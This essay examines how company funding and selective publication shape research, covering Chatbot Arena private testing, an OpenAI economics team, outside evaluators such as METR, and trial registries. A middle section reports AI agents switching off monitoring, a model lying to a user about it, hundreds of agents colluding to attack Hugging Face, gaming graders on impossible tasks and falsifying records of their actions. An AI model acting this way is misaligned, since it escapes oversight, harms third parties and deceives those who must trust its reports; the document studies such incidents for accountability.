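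Companies can also apply different standards to favorable and unfavorable results. One internal Meta study of well-being counted a benefit as significant at p < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in ten. The election study found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. The raw p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers judged the drop not significant, though it would have met the threshold used for well-being. The correction was good practice, and different teams wrote the two papers, so the difference may not have been planned. It will still mislead readers who compare the published benefits with the published harms.

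Readers often can't tell which academics have ties to a company. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its open grants or fellowships, and a database search found 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. These figures don't show how many recipients failed to acknowledge Meta's support, because one counts people and the other counts papers. The 472 papers could be less than a quarter of the total if each recipient wrote two with Meta's support, or all of them if most recipients were students who published nothing from their fellowships. Better evidence of inadequate disclosure comes from several papers whose authors named an industry funder and then declared that they had no competing interests.

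### Testing many models and showing one

The best-measured case of selective publication in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise high scores. A model that leads another by 17 points wins about 52% of the votes between them.

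Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names, then release one and leave the other scores unpublished. Between January and March 2025 they counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, all tested in the period before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

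Submitting several similar models and reporting only the best score is a form of biased production, with the similar models taking the place of very small studies. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of several is usually too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other companies' models scored between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

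LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the better score still benefits from the noise. The table gives a rough estimate of the average gain from testing identical copies and publishing the best score, assuming evenly matched opponents and no tied votes.

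| Identical copies tested | Average gain with 1,000 votes each | Average gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the table. Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The gain depends on how much the versions differ, which they had to assume. Gaining 100 points from 10 versions requires a typical spread of about 65 points, while gaining 50 points from 20 versions requires a spread of only 27.

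LMArena's better argument is that the part of a model's score due to luck shrinks after release, because visitors keep voting and the new votes played no part in choosing which version to release. If a model had 3,000 votes in testing and gets 3,000 more, about half of the gain from luck disappears. If the versions really do differ, the company has found the one that voters like best, and its score will stay high. LMArena considers this a useful service to developers.

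The paper discloses that most of its lead researchers work at Cohere, which sells models that compete on LMArena. LMArena denies favouring anyone and says every developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

After the criticism, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. In September, LMArena (2025) published a stricter policy, which treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. But developers may still test several versions, and LMArena still sends them those results privately and removes the models. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that this hides information the public could use. The published score is now more accurate,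 but readers still can't find out how many versions the developer tested.

Arena voters judge which answer they prefer, not which model is safe, and the case is not evidence that any company has picked its safety results this way. But the same arithmetic would apply to safety tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations and a safety test puts it through 100 of them. It will misbehave at most once in about 4% of such tests. If a company tested 27 equally unsafe versions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did that well, and the company could release that version and report its result accurately. A new test by someone else after the company chose that version would expose the error, as new votes do on the Arena.

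### An economics team at OpenAI

The evidence that AI companies hold back research on their products' effects comes mainly from former employees. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on how AI might damage the economy. Its four anonymous sources said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the company's economic research team.

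One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He then joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. WIRED also described a message in which Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, urged OpenAI to act as a responsible leader and take charge of outcomes.

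Both accounts could be true. Suppose a team publishes ten papers a year, five of them about lost jobs. If the company doubles the team's output and all the new papers are about benefits, the share on lost jobs falls from a half to a quarter without anyone blocking a paper. Researchers who care about job losses would still feel that the team had become an advocate. Telling this apart from suppression would require a list of the papers that the team drafted but OpenAI did not release. The four sources describe a reluctance to publish, which is more than a change of emphasis, but no such list is public.

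### When companies publish bad news

AI companies also publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained to work on long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

OpenAI has also disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems while working on a task, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In one case, the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, reportedly lied to the user about it. In August 2026, OpenAI let outsiders publish a report on how hundreds of its AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test.

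A company gets less credit for admitting something that would have come out anyway. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. OpenAI gets more credit for disclosing the failures in internal use, because only employees had seen them.

Admissions of this kind are good evidence that a failure can happen, because a company has little reason to invent one. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a model can switch off its monitor. Readers cannot reliably estimate how often such failures happen from these admissions, because they do not know how many other cases the company saw and did not report.

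A series of admissions does not show that a company is candid either. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to publish every serious failure or only one in five, and equally likely to have about three serious failures a year or about fifteen. The company then publishes three, as she would expect from a candid company with three failures or a selective one with fifteen. By Bayes' rule, her credence that the company is candid moves from 50% to 48%, so the three admissions are almost no evidence about its honesty. They would be evidence of candour only if she had independent reason to believe that failures were rare.

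Some admissions also help the company. OpenAI concluded that its internal failures "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its existing policy of gradual release. More damagingly, the post also disclosed that the company's earlier tests had missed the failures. This is a reason to trust clean results on those tests less, whatever else OpenAI left out.

### What outside evaluators may see and say

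Independent evaluators could find out how much a company leaves out, if it gives them access. The best known are small nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. CNBC (2026) reports that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff and had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses. Its report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI paid nothing for the work. METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth for the investigation, a small amount compared with its other income.

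In a different arrangement, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to place staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, inside Anthropic to test its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation and said that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors also have to worry about whether they will lose business after an unfavourable report.

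An evaluator that takes no money can still lose its access. METR admits in a footnote to its report that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions as they drafted, edited and negotiated what to leave out. METR stands by its main conclusions, but this unusually frank admission is a reason to give the report's mild passages less weight than the findings that hurt OpenAI.

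Some of the findings reflect badly on OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that would grade their work. They also learned to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

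Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, did the investigation in six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry, or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, though the two organizations had agreed in advance that METR could describe the terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

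After METR pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them fuller records. A company that only wanted a favourable report would have had little reason to do that.

METR's normal evaluations also come with limits on what it can publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a version without some of its usual restrictions and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication.

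To make up for such limits, METR begins some reports with a sentence about what the company removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the text indicates it. A reader who trusts METR can therefore infer from the absence of a warning that nothing important was removed, which is not possible with a company's own report. But the sentence doesn't cover records that METR never saw.

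The August report could establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's fix would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

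Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain the material the evaluators are shown and tell them what else exists. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

The dispute began on 1 September, when the news site The Information published leaked information that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. The three researchers had pressed OpenAI not to adopt designs that would make this impossible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the article "confused", but he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could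 monitor.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account of what followed. OpenAI's security staff suspected that the three had passed secrets about the company's model designs to Greenblatt. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

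OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it parted ways with the researchers.

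The researchers deny that they shared confidential information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He also described disappearing messages as ordinary security practice. Balesni had shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed the company's secrets first. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving confidential information to reporters.

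Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for legal reasons, or publicly explained what the three employees did. A company with valuable designs has good cause to investigate a leak, and self-deleting messages make it harder for employees to prove their innocence. But all three employees had criticised the company's direction.

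The dismissed employees worked closely with outsiders. This is some evidence that OpenAI held a grudge, but it would be likely even without one, because an investigation into leaks to safety organisations naturally starts with the employees who talk to them. For the same reason, the investigation may discourage other staff from talking to outsiders, whatever its motive. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators will still see what the company gives them, but they will have more trouble learning what to ask for.

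In a letter published on 8 October, the three fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to write clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with the recommendations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is weak evidence of its intentions. Clear written rules would be better evidence, because employees could rely on them.

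Later in October, OpenAI announced that researchers from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company in a pilot to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", with office space and internal tools, and told its employees to share information with them. It made an exception for model architectures, the basic designs of its systems, because of the risk of leaks. Companies compete on those designs, but the designs also affect whether anyone can read a model's reasoning, so METR might find that a new model is harder to monitor without being able to learn why.

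## When a funder's priorities are legitimate

An AI company that withholds a finding about its own model plainly interferes with what outsiders can know. Its decision to fund some questions and not others is harder to judge, because every funder has to choose.

A funder sets legitimate priorities when it chooses which questions to pay for and leaves the answers to the researchers. Epistemic capture begins when the funder's preferred answer determines which findings are produced or shared. A funder that is only setting priorities would pay for the same studies and publish the same results if it wanted the opposite answer, provided each study's cost and importance stayed the same. A drug company that publishes only trials that favor its drug would publish a different set if it sold the rival drug.

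A funder's priorities can be objectionable without amounting to capture. Schroeder (2024) points out that people want medical findings to be free of the funder's wishes, yet also criticise drug companies for largely ignoring the diseases of the global poor. These views are consistent, because a company that ignores malaria leaves people ignorant about it but does not mislead them.

### What an informed public would ask for

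The philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed a standard for research priorities, which he calls well-ordered science. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an imagined meeting in which people with different preferences learn the relevant facts, revise their preferences out of respect for one another and agree which problems matter most. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success, a disinterested arbitrator draws up possible research agendas, and the participants vote. Science is well ordered if its actual agenda matches the one this meeting would have chosen.

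Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science*, objects that nobody can know what the meeting would have chosen, so policy makers have nothing to compare an agenda with. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that we have no reason to adopt the ideal. Larroulet Philippi's objection is hard to answer when comparing two reasonable agendas, but it matters less in extreme cases. Few informed citizens would have voted for the tobacco companies' programme, which promised to investigate smoking and health and then paid mostly for other things.

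Even a perfect record of the votes wouldn't reveal capture, though. Informed citizens in 1980 would surely have wanted research on preventing sudden death after a heart attack, and drug companies paid for much of it. The problem was how the researchers measured success. Kitcher's standard also applies to a society's research as a whole, so one company's narrow list of topics doesn't violate it if other funders cover the rest.

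### How a question can fix its answer

In *Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that people may choose projects because of what they value. When scientists weigh evidence, their values may influence how much evidence they demand but may not replace it. On this view, a company does nothing wrong by funding whatever topic it likes. But Douglas adds that the choice of research substantially alters what scientists conclude. She cites Hugh Lacey's complaint that researchers have put far more effort into genetically modified crops than into locally based farming methods. Even if every study of the crops were accurate, farmers would know much more about what the crops can do than about what the local methods can do.

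*A New Direction for Science and Values* (Hicks 2014) gives a stronger example from archaeology. Men in the field treated weapons, which they assumed men had made, as the important evidence about early humans, while women mostly studied the simpler stone flakes found on house floors. The weapons then supported the theory that men's hunting drove human evolution. When feminist archaeologists set out to study women's work, they were choosing a research programme, rejecting the accepted theory and challenging its standards of evidence. Hicks argues that these are three descriptions of one activity, so there is no clear boundary between picking a question and judging a claim.

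Companies can also influence the concepts that researchers use to frame their questions. *The promise and perils of industry‐funded science* (Holman and Elliott, 2018) sorts industry's influence by the stage of research it affects. According to *What, Me Worry?*, which summarises this scheme, influence can begin with concepts, as when drug companies turn ordinary suffering into a treatable disease. "Safety" is a similar concept in AI. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that companies' research concentrates on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. If "safe" comes to mean that a model passed its pre-release tests, a company can show that its model is safe without anyone studying the people who use it.

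### Four checks and where they fail

Outsiders can still look for signs of capture, most directly by checking whether a funder chose a study because the question was important or because of the answer it expected. Suppose a company can afford one of two studies, one with a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw and one with a 5% chance. If the flaws are equally bad, a company that wants to prevent harm should pay for the study with the 50% chance. But if the less likely flaw would do twenty times the damage, looking for it is worth twice as much (0.05 × 20 = 1, against 0.5). An outsider who sees the company fund the study with the 5% chance can't tell whether it was trying to prevent the greater harm or hoping to find nothing, unless it recorded its estimate of the damage beforehand.

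Funders are right to turn down studies whose results they can already predict. The sign of capture is turning them down only when the predicted results are unfavorable. A sincere funder can pass this check and still mislead a field, as the makers of the heart drugs may have done.

Another check is whether the funder would publish the results whichever way they came out. A firm promise to do so rules out biased production, but not industrial selection or distraction. The tobacco committee could easily have kept such a promise, since few of its grantees studied smoking. A refusal to publish is also not always a sign of capture. A laboratory that finds an easy way to make a model explain how to build a weapon has good reason to keep the method secret, but not to hide that the weakness exists.

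Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a funder keeps its promise. *Industry-funded research and publishing independence* (2015) notes that people without access to a university library pay about $30 per article in subscription journals, so they can't search a funded group's work for unfavourable findings. The promise also may not cover the company's own staff. Matias and Epps write that in 2019 Meta announced $50,000 grants for six outside scientists studying Instagram and well-being. According to a court ruling they cite, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing internal researchers to amend their work to limit the company's liability.

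One funder's narrow priorities matter much less if researchers with a rival programme can get money elsewhere. Robert Kehoe's lead laboratory could mislead officials for decades because it had almost no competitors. In AI, the imbalance between corporate and public funding is large. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

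Money from other sources helps only if the people who distribute it judge research differently. Holman and Bruner warn in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that independent funding can make the problem worse unless further restrictions apply. In the earlier example, the subsidised scientists came to produce about 47% of all trials. An independent funder with no interest in the drug would still give them about 47% of its money if it awarded grants in proportion to output. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests how this could happen in AI. If papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations, a public funder that uses citations to award grants will tend to repeat the companies' choices, whether or not the papers are better.

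A last check is whether other researchers can challenge the method. *Addressing Industry-Funded Research with Criteria for Objectivity* (2022) concludes that transparency and reproducibility are limited tests of industry's research and that effective criticism is more promising. Anyone who repeated the heart-drug studies, for example, would have seen the extra beats disappear again, so only critics who questioned the measure could expose the mistake.

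Companies can also misuse criticism, as the tobacco industry did when it kept demanding more proof. Douglas suggests watching whether a scientist's claims change with new evidence. A scientist whose claims never change is either applying an extreme standard of proof or treating a preference as evidence. Before paying for a method, a funder could apply this test to itself by naming the result that would make it abandon the method.

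These checks reveal more about a funder's whole list of grants than about any single grant. In *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, Bravo and Elliott describe industrial selection and distraction as operating across the scientific literature and community, where a reader of one study would not see them.

### Hard cases

A company might fund interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, but no work on whether companies should slow development. This preference is common. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how little safety research documents harm to Black communities, found that 34.9% of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 concerned interpretability. This doesn't show that company money caused the focus, since many researchers find interpretability interesting for its own sake.

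A company that funds interpretability research has no duty to pay for the case against its own business. Interpretability can also produce results the company doesn't want, since researchers' failure to tell what a model is computing is a reason to slow down AI development. The company's priority is legitimate if it would publish such a failure and somebody else pays for research on the pace of development. The priority becomes industrial distraction if the company answers questions about pace by pointing to its progress in interpretability. The situation would be closer to capture if researchers stopped regarding pace as a serious subject. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of experts' views, argues that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, by concentrating on evaluating what models can do, have influenced which gaps researchers think are worth filling and which methods they consider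 rigorous.

A charity that funds work on AI risk has nothing to sell, but if it is confident enough in its views, it can have no reason to test them. Suppose it is 95% sure that some risk is real, and a researcher proposes a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A negative result would lower the charity's odds from 19 to 19 × 0.2/0.8 = 4.75, leaving it 83% sure. If it would change its grants only below 50%, neither result would affect what it does, so the study looks like a waste of money. Three negative results in a row would change its plans, while someone who started at 50% would drop to 20% after one. The charity is reasoning correctly and would happily publish either result, but its grantees never test its main assumption.

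Sceptics of that assumption therefore need money from someone else. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an institution to watch for AI systems escaping human control, recommends philanthropic money because it is independent of the companies. It also warns that philanthropic funders are not democratically accountable and have their own assumptions about the nature and timing of AI risk. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $400 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, about four-fifths of the total for the first four funders in its table. It projects that this share will fall to about three-fifths in 2026 as the others grow, with the OpenAI Foundation going from nothing to $250 million. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues for a second large funder. But more funders may not bring more opinions, since Coefficient's head says that his organisation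 and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes, according to The Next Web (2026).

UK AISI, a public institute, takes company money for its Alignment Project but runs the selection itself. OpenAI's contribution looks legitimate because it came after applications had closed. Earlier funders could score applications, so to judge whether their funding was legitimate, an outsider would need to know whether their scores changed the outcome.

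Independent selection also doesn't stop contributors from influencing the next call for proposals. An institute that hopes for another contribution might leave out topics its contributors dislike, and reviewers' scores wouldn't show it. Comparing the institute's lists of priorities from before and after a company joined would give better evidence.

OpenAI says it is interested in "empirically grounded" work for its fellowship. This preference about method is reasonable, because experiments can prove a researcher wrong in ways that speculative arguments often can't. But it favours questions about models that already exist, and good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence about the behaviour of much stronger ones.

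In practice, "empirical" can also come to mean only what a computer can score. *Whose Safety?* found that 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in use. Studies of people are empirical too, but they cost more, and *Studying People to Study AI* urges funders to allow for this. A company that gives every project the same modest budget will mostly get benchmarks, even if it never asks for them.

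Capture would appear as a double standard for evidence. Hicks considers how a drug company could demand very little evidence that its drug works but a great deal of evidence that it does harm. In a case he discusses involving the painkiller Vioxx, industry scientists recorded a heart attack victim's cause of death as unknown to avoid raising concerns. An AI company would be doing something similar if it dismissed warnings about future models as speculation but accepted equally speculative assurances that its safeguards would keep working.

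A company may fund only the problems its models can help solve, and speed is a fair reason to fund these first. But the company's product then determines which problems count as solvable, and the record of successes will make the product look better than it is. Suppose a field has 100 open problems and the company's models can help with 30. The company funds those 30, and researchers solve 24. It can truthfully report that researchers using its models solved 80% of the problems it funded, although 76 of the 100 remain open. The problems it didn't fund may include the most dangerous ones, since a problem's importance doesn't depend on whether a model can help solve it. The record would also support the claim that AI systems can do much of the work of making AI safe, which is a claim AI companies have reason to like.

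### Whether any funder is neutral

Some people defend company money on the ground that all these funders want something. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that studies of science funding have found excessive conservatism, biased peer review and too much hype. Charities have convictions, and independent scientists may have them too. Undark describes researchers with food-industry grants who suspect their independently funded colleagues of "white hat bias", a distortion caused by anti-industry zeal. *What, Me Worry?* quotes the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, who doubts that an "epistemically correct research agenda" exists. The defenders say that if there is no neutral agenda, nobody can call a company's agenda biased, and its money is no worse than anyone else's.

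The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. *What, Me Worry?* accepts that no agenda is uniquely right but argues that some are still harmful, as the tobacco industry's was. The argument also fails to separate choosing questions from reporting answers. Nobody can choose questions neutrally, but a funder can commit to publishing whatever the researchers find. The fact that governments choose topics too doesn't excuse a company that hides a result.

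A company might reply that it values profit above truth and is entitled to. Hicks answers, in Douglas's summary, that the drug industry's real purpose is good health, so a company that distorts research for profit defeats its own purpose. Many executives would dispute that this is their industry's purpose. The answer works better for safety research, because a company that funds such research has already said that it wants its products to be safe.

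Funders' biases also do less harm when they differ. Suppose each of five funders has a 40% chance of neglecting an important question. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all five neglect it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they all have the same reason, it is 40%. AI companies compete with one another, but most would lose money if governments slowed the whole industry, so they are unlikely to fund research on slowing AI that their competitors neglect. Charities whose staff think alike about AI risk are also likely to neglect the same questions.

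Others defend public funding on the grounds that governments have obligations to their citizens. *Private money cannot replace public funding of science* (Oreskes, 2026) describes how American federal agencies supported work, such as mapping, that met broad needs and that private bodies could not adequately support. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What's Wrong with Billionaires Dictating the US Science Agenda?* argues that only the federal government has an obligation to spend on research that serves the public. Such an obligation gives citizens grounds for complaint, but it doesn't show that governments meet it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, very little work has examined whether research funding systems benefit the public.

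Company money may also make research harder to challenge. Studies reviewed in *What, Me Worry?* found that researchers with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials and tended to delay publication. Some may have been protecting patentable work, but critics still had less to examine.

Defenders of company funding are right that it is not always worse. *What, Me Worry?* gives the example of oil companies, which fund a lot of exploration research. A company deciding where to drill gains nothing from overly optimistic geology, because it bears the losses from its own mistakes. An AI company is in much the same position when it studies whether its model writes working code. But when the harm falls on other people or appears only years later, a company can keep believing a comfortable answer with few consequences for itself.

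## Which safeguards stop which kind of steering

Without committing fraud, a company can steer a field through selective sharing, biased production, industrial selection or industrial distraction. Most safeguards work against only one or two of these. Public funding can even strengthen industrial selection if the funder awards grants in the usual way.

### Public money

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* adds a public funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, to the simulated community in which a company pays scientists whose methods make its drug look good. This funder has no stake in the drug and supports every scientist who runs more than 75 trials a round. The community became less likely to reach the truth when the funder counted company-funded trials toward that threshold, and considerably more likely when it ignored them.

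A rough calculation from the model's settings explains the difference. Without outside money, scientists run between 50 and 100 trials a round, so about half pass the threshold. The company pays for 20 extra trials for each scientist it favours, so those who would have run more than 55, about 90% of the favoured group, now pass. The table assumes that a public grant pays for 100 trials.

| Who pays | Average trials per company-funded scientist | Average trials per other scientist | Ratio |
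|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | 95 | 75 | 1.27 |
| Company, and a public funder that counts company trials | 185 | 125 | 1.48 |
| Company, and a public funder that ignores company trials | 145 | 125 | 1.16 |

The higher the ratio, the more newcomers learn the company's favoured methods. A public funder that ignores company trials can bring the ratio closer to 1 by spending more, but one that counts them pushes it further from 1.

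Something similar may have happened with the heart drugs of the 1980s, since many of the researchers the companies paid also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Holman and Bruner also discuss a 2014 guide for academics who accept industry money, which recommends protecting whistleblowers, keeping the freedom to publish and finding several funders. They argue that researchers could follow this advice perfectly and still not prevent industrial selection, and in the heart-drug case there was nothing for a whistleblower to report.

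Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that Holman and Bruner never explain how a public funder would know which trials a company had paid for, since scientists often fail to disclose their ties. In the calculation above, if the funder misses the company's support for a third of the scientists who receive it, about 63% of company-funded scientists win public grants, and the ratio returns to 1.27. If it misses more than a third, public money increases the company's advantage, however big the grants are.

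Ignoring company-funded work also has a drawback that the model leaves out, because some of that work is good and the scientists who did it may be the best applicants. The rule does nothing about researchers who adopted the favoured method without taking company money, as many cardiologists did.

The effect of public money on the other kinds of steering depends on which research it funds. Enough independent studies can outweigh a company's one-sided publications. Funding research on a cause that a company wants people to forget is the most direct answer to distraction. But funding many small studies gives a company more spurious results to publicise.

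### Drawing lots

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto gave their simulated community a funder that picks scientists at random. When both this funder and the company were active, the community took longer on average to agree on the truth than with random funding alone, and in some runs it never did. But with random funding present, the company could reverse the consensus only in communities with more varied methods. The researchers describe random funding as an effective counterweight, although in their results it delayed the company's influence more than it removed it.

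The delay makes sense if a lottery only dilutes the company's choices. Suppose the company pays each scientist who suits it in 75% of rounds and each of the others in 25%, while the random funder pays every scientist for a separate study in 50% of rounds. Scientists who suit the company then run 1.25 studies a round and the others run 0.75, so their advantage falls from 3:1 to 5:3. By this calculation, methods would have to vary about twice as much before most studies favoured the company.

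Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto call lotteries worth exploring and ask for models that include their drawbacks before anyone commits to them. They also accept that a merit system might work better if companies had no part in research. Most proposals for real lotteries draw only among applications that have passed an initial quality review, and this review could again favor company-funded scientists. If reviewers counted company-funded output, as the public funder in the other model did, 90% of the company's scientists and 50% of the rest would enter the draw, and a fair draw would preserve that advantage.

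New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards some of its grants by lottery, and the Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries to choose between proposals that reviewers rate equally. These schemes were not designed to test whether lotteries limit company influence, so the argument that they do is still based on simulations.

### Registering trials

Medicine's main defence against biased production is the trial registry, a public list where researchers describe a trial and name its main outcome, ideally before the trial starts. A 1997 US law created the largest one, ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2005 leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 law required the results of many trials to be posted.

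Trials funded by the US government provide striking evidence that registration matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8%) found a significant benefit.

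Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If none of these 12 was among the two successes, and the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have claimed success, almost the same rate as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The timing also seems to be a problem, because 18 of the 25 later trials in their table received their first funding before 2000. Many of the researchers probably chose their main outcomes before they had to register, so registration may explain why they kept to those outcomes but not why they chose them. Kaplan and Irvin also warn that the result may not apply to trials sponsored by companies.

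A broader comparison found a smaller and less certain effect. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, collected 322 trials from 67 pooled analyses. Researchers had registered only 74 on time, and the others tended to report larger effects. If a trial registered on time found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, a comparable trial not registered on time would find a cut of about 35%, though the margin of error just includes no difference. Companies registered their trials on time more often than non-profit funders did (34% against 23%). Since company trials also tend to have more favourable results, this would have made the gap between trials registered on time and the rest look smaller.

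Evidence from antidepressant trials suggests that registration also helps get trials published. All 22 trials of newer antidepressants for which Turner and colleagues list a registry number were published in journals. The five unpublished trials of vilazodone have no registry number, but drugmakers may have run them before journals began to require registration.

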